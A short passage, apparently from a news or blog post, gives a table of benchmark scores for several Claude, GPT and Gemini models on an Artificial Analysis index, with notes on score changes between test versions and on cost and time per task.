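| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
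| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 50 |

\* Calculated from the five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra that Artificial Analysis reported.

Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in October. The extra point may come from version 5.0.1, a November patch for which the company regraded every model on the physics test.

Fable 5.2 scores 65 on version 5, about 15 points ahead of Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 received 66 at the start of September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, compared with $6.24 and 19 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost.
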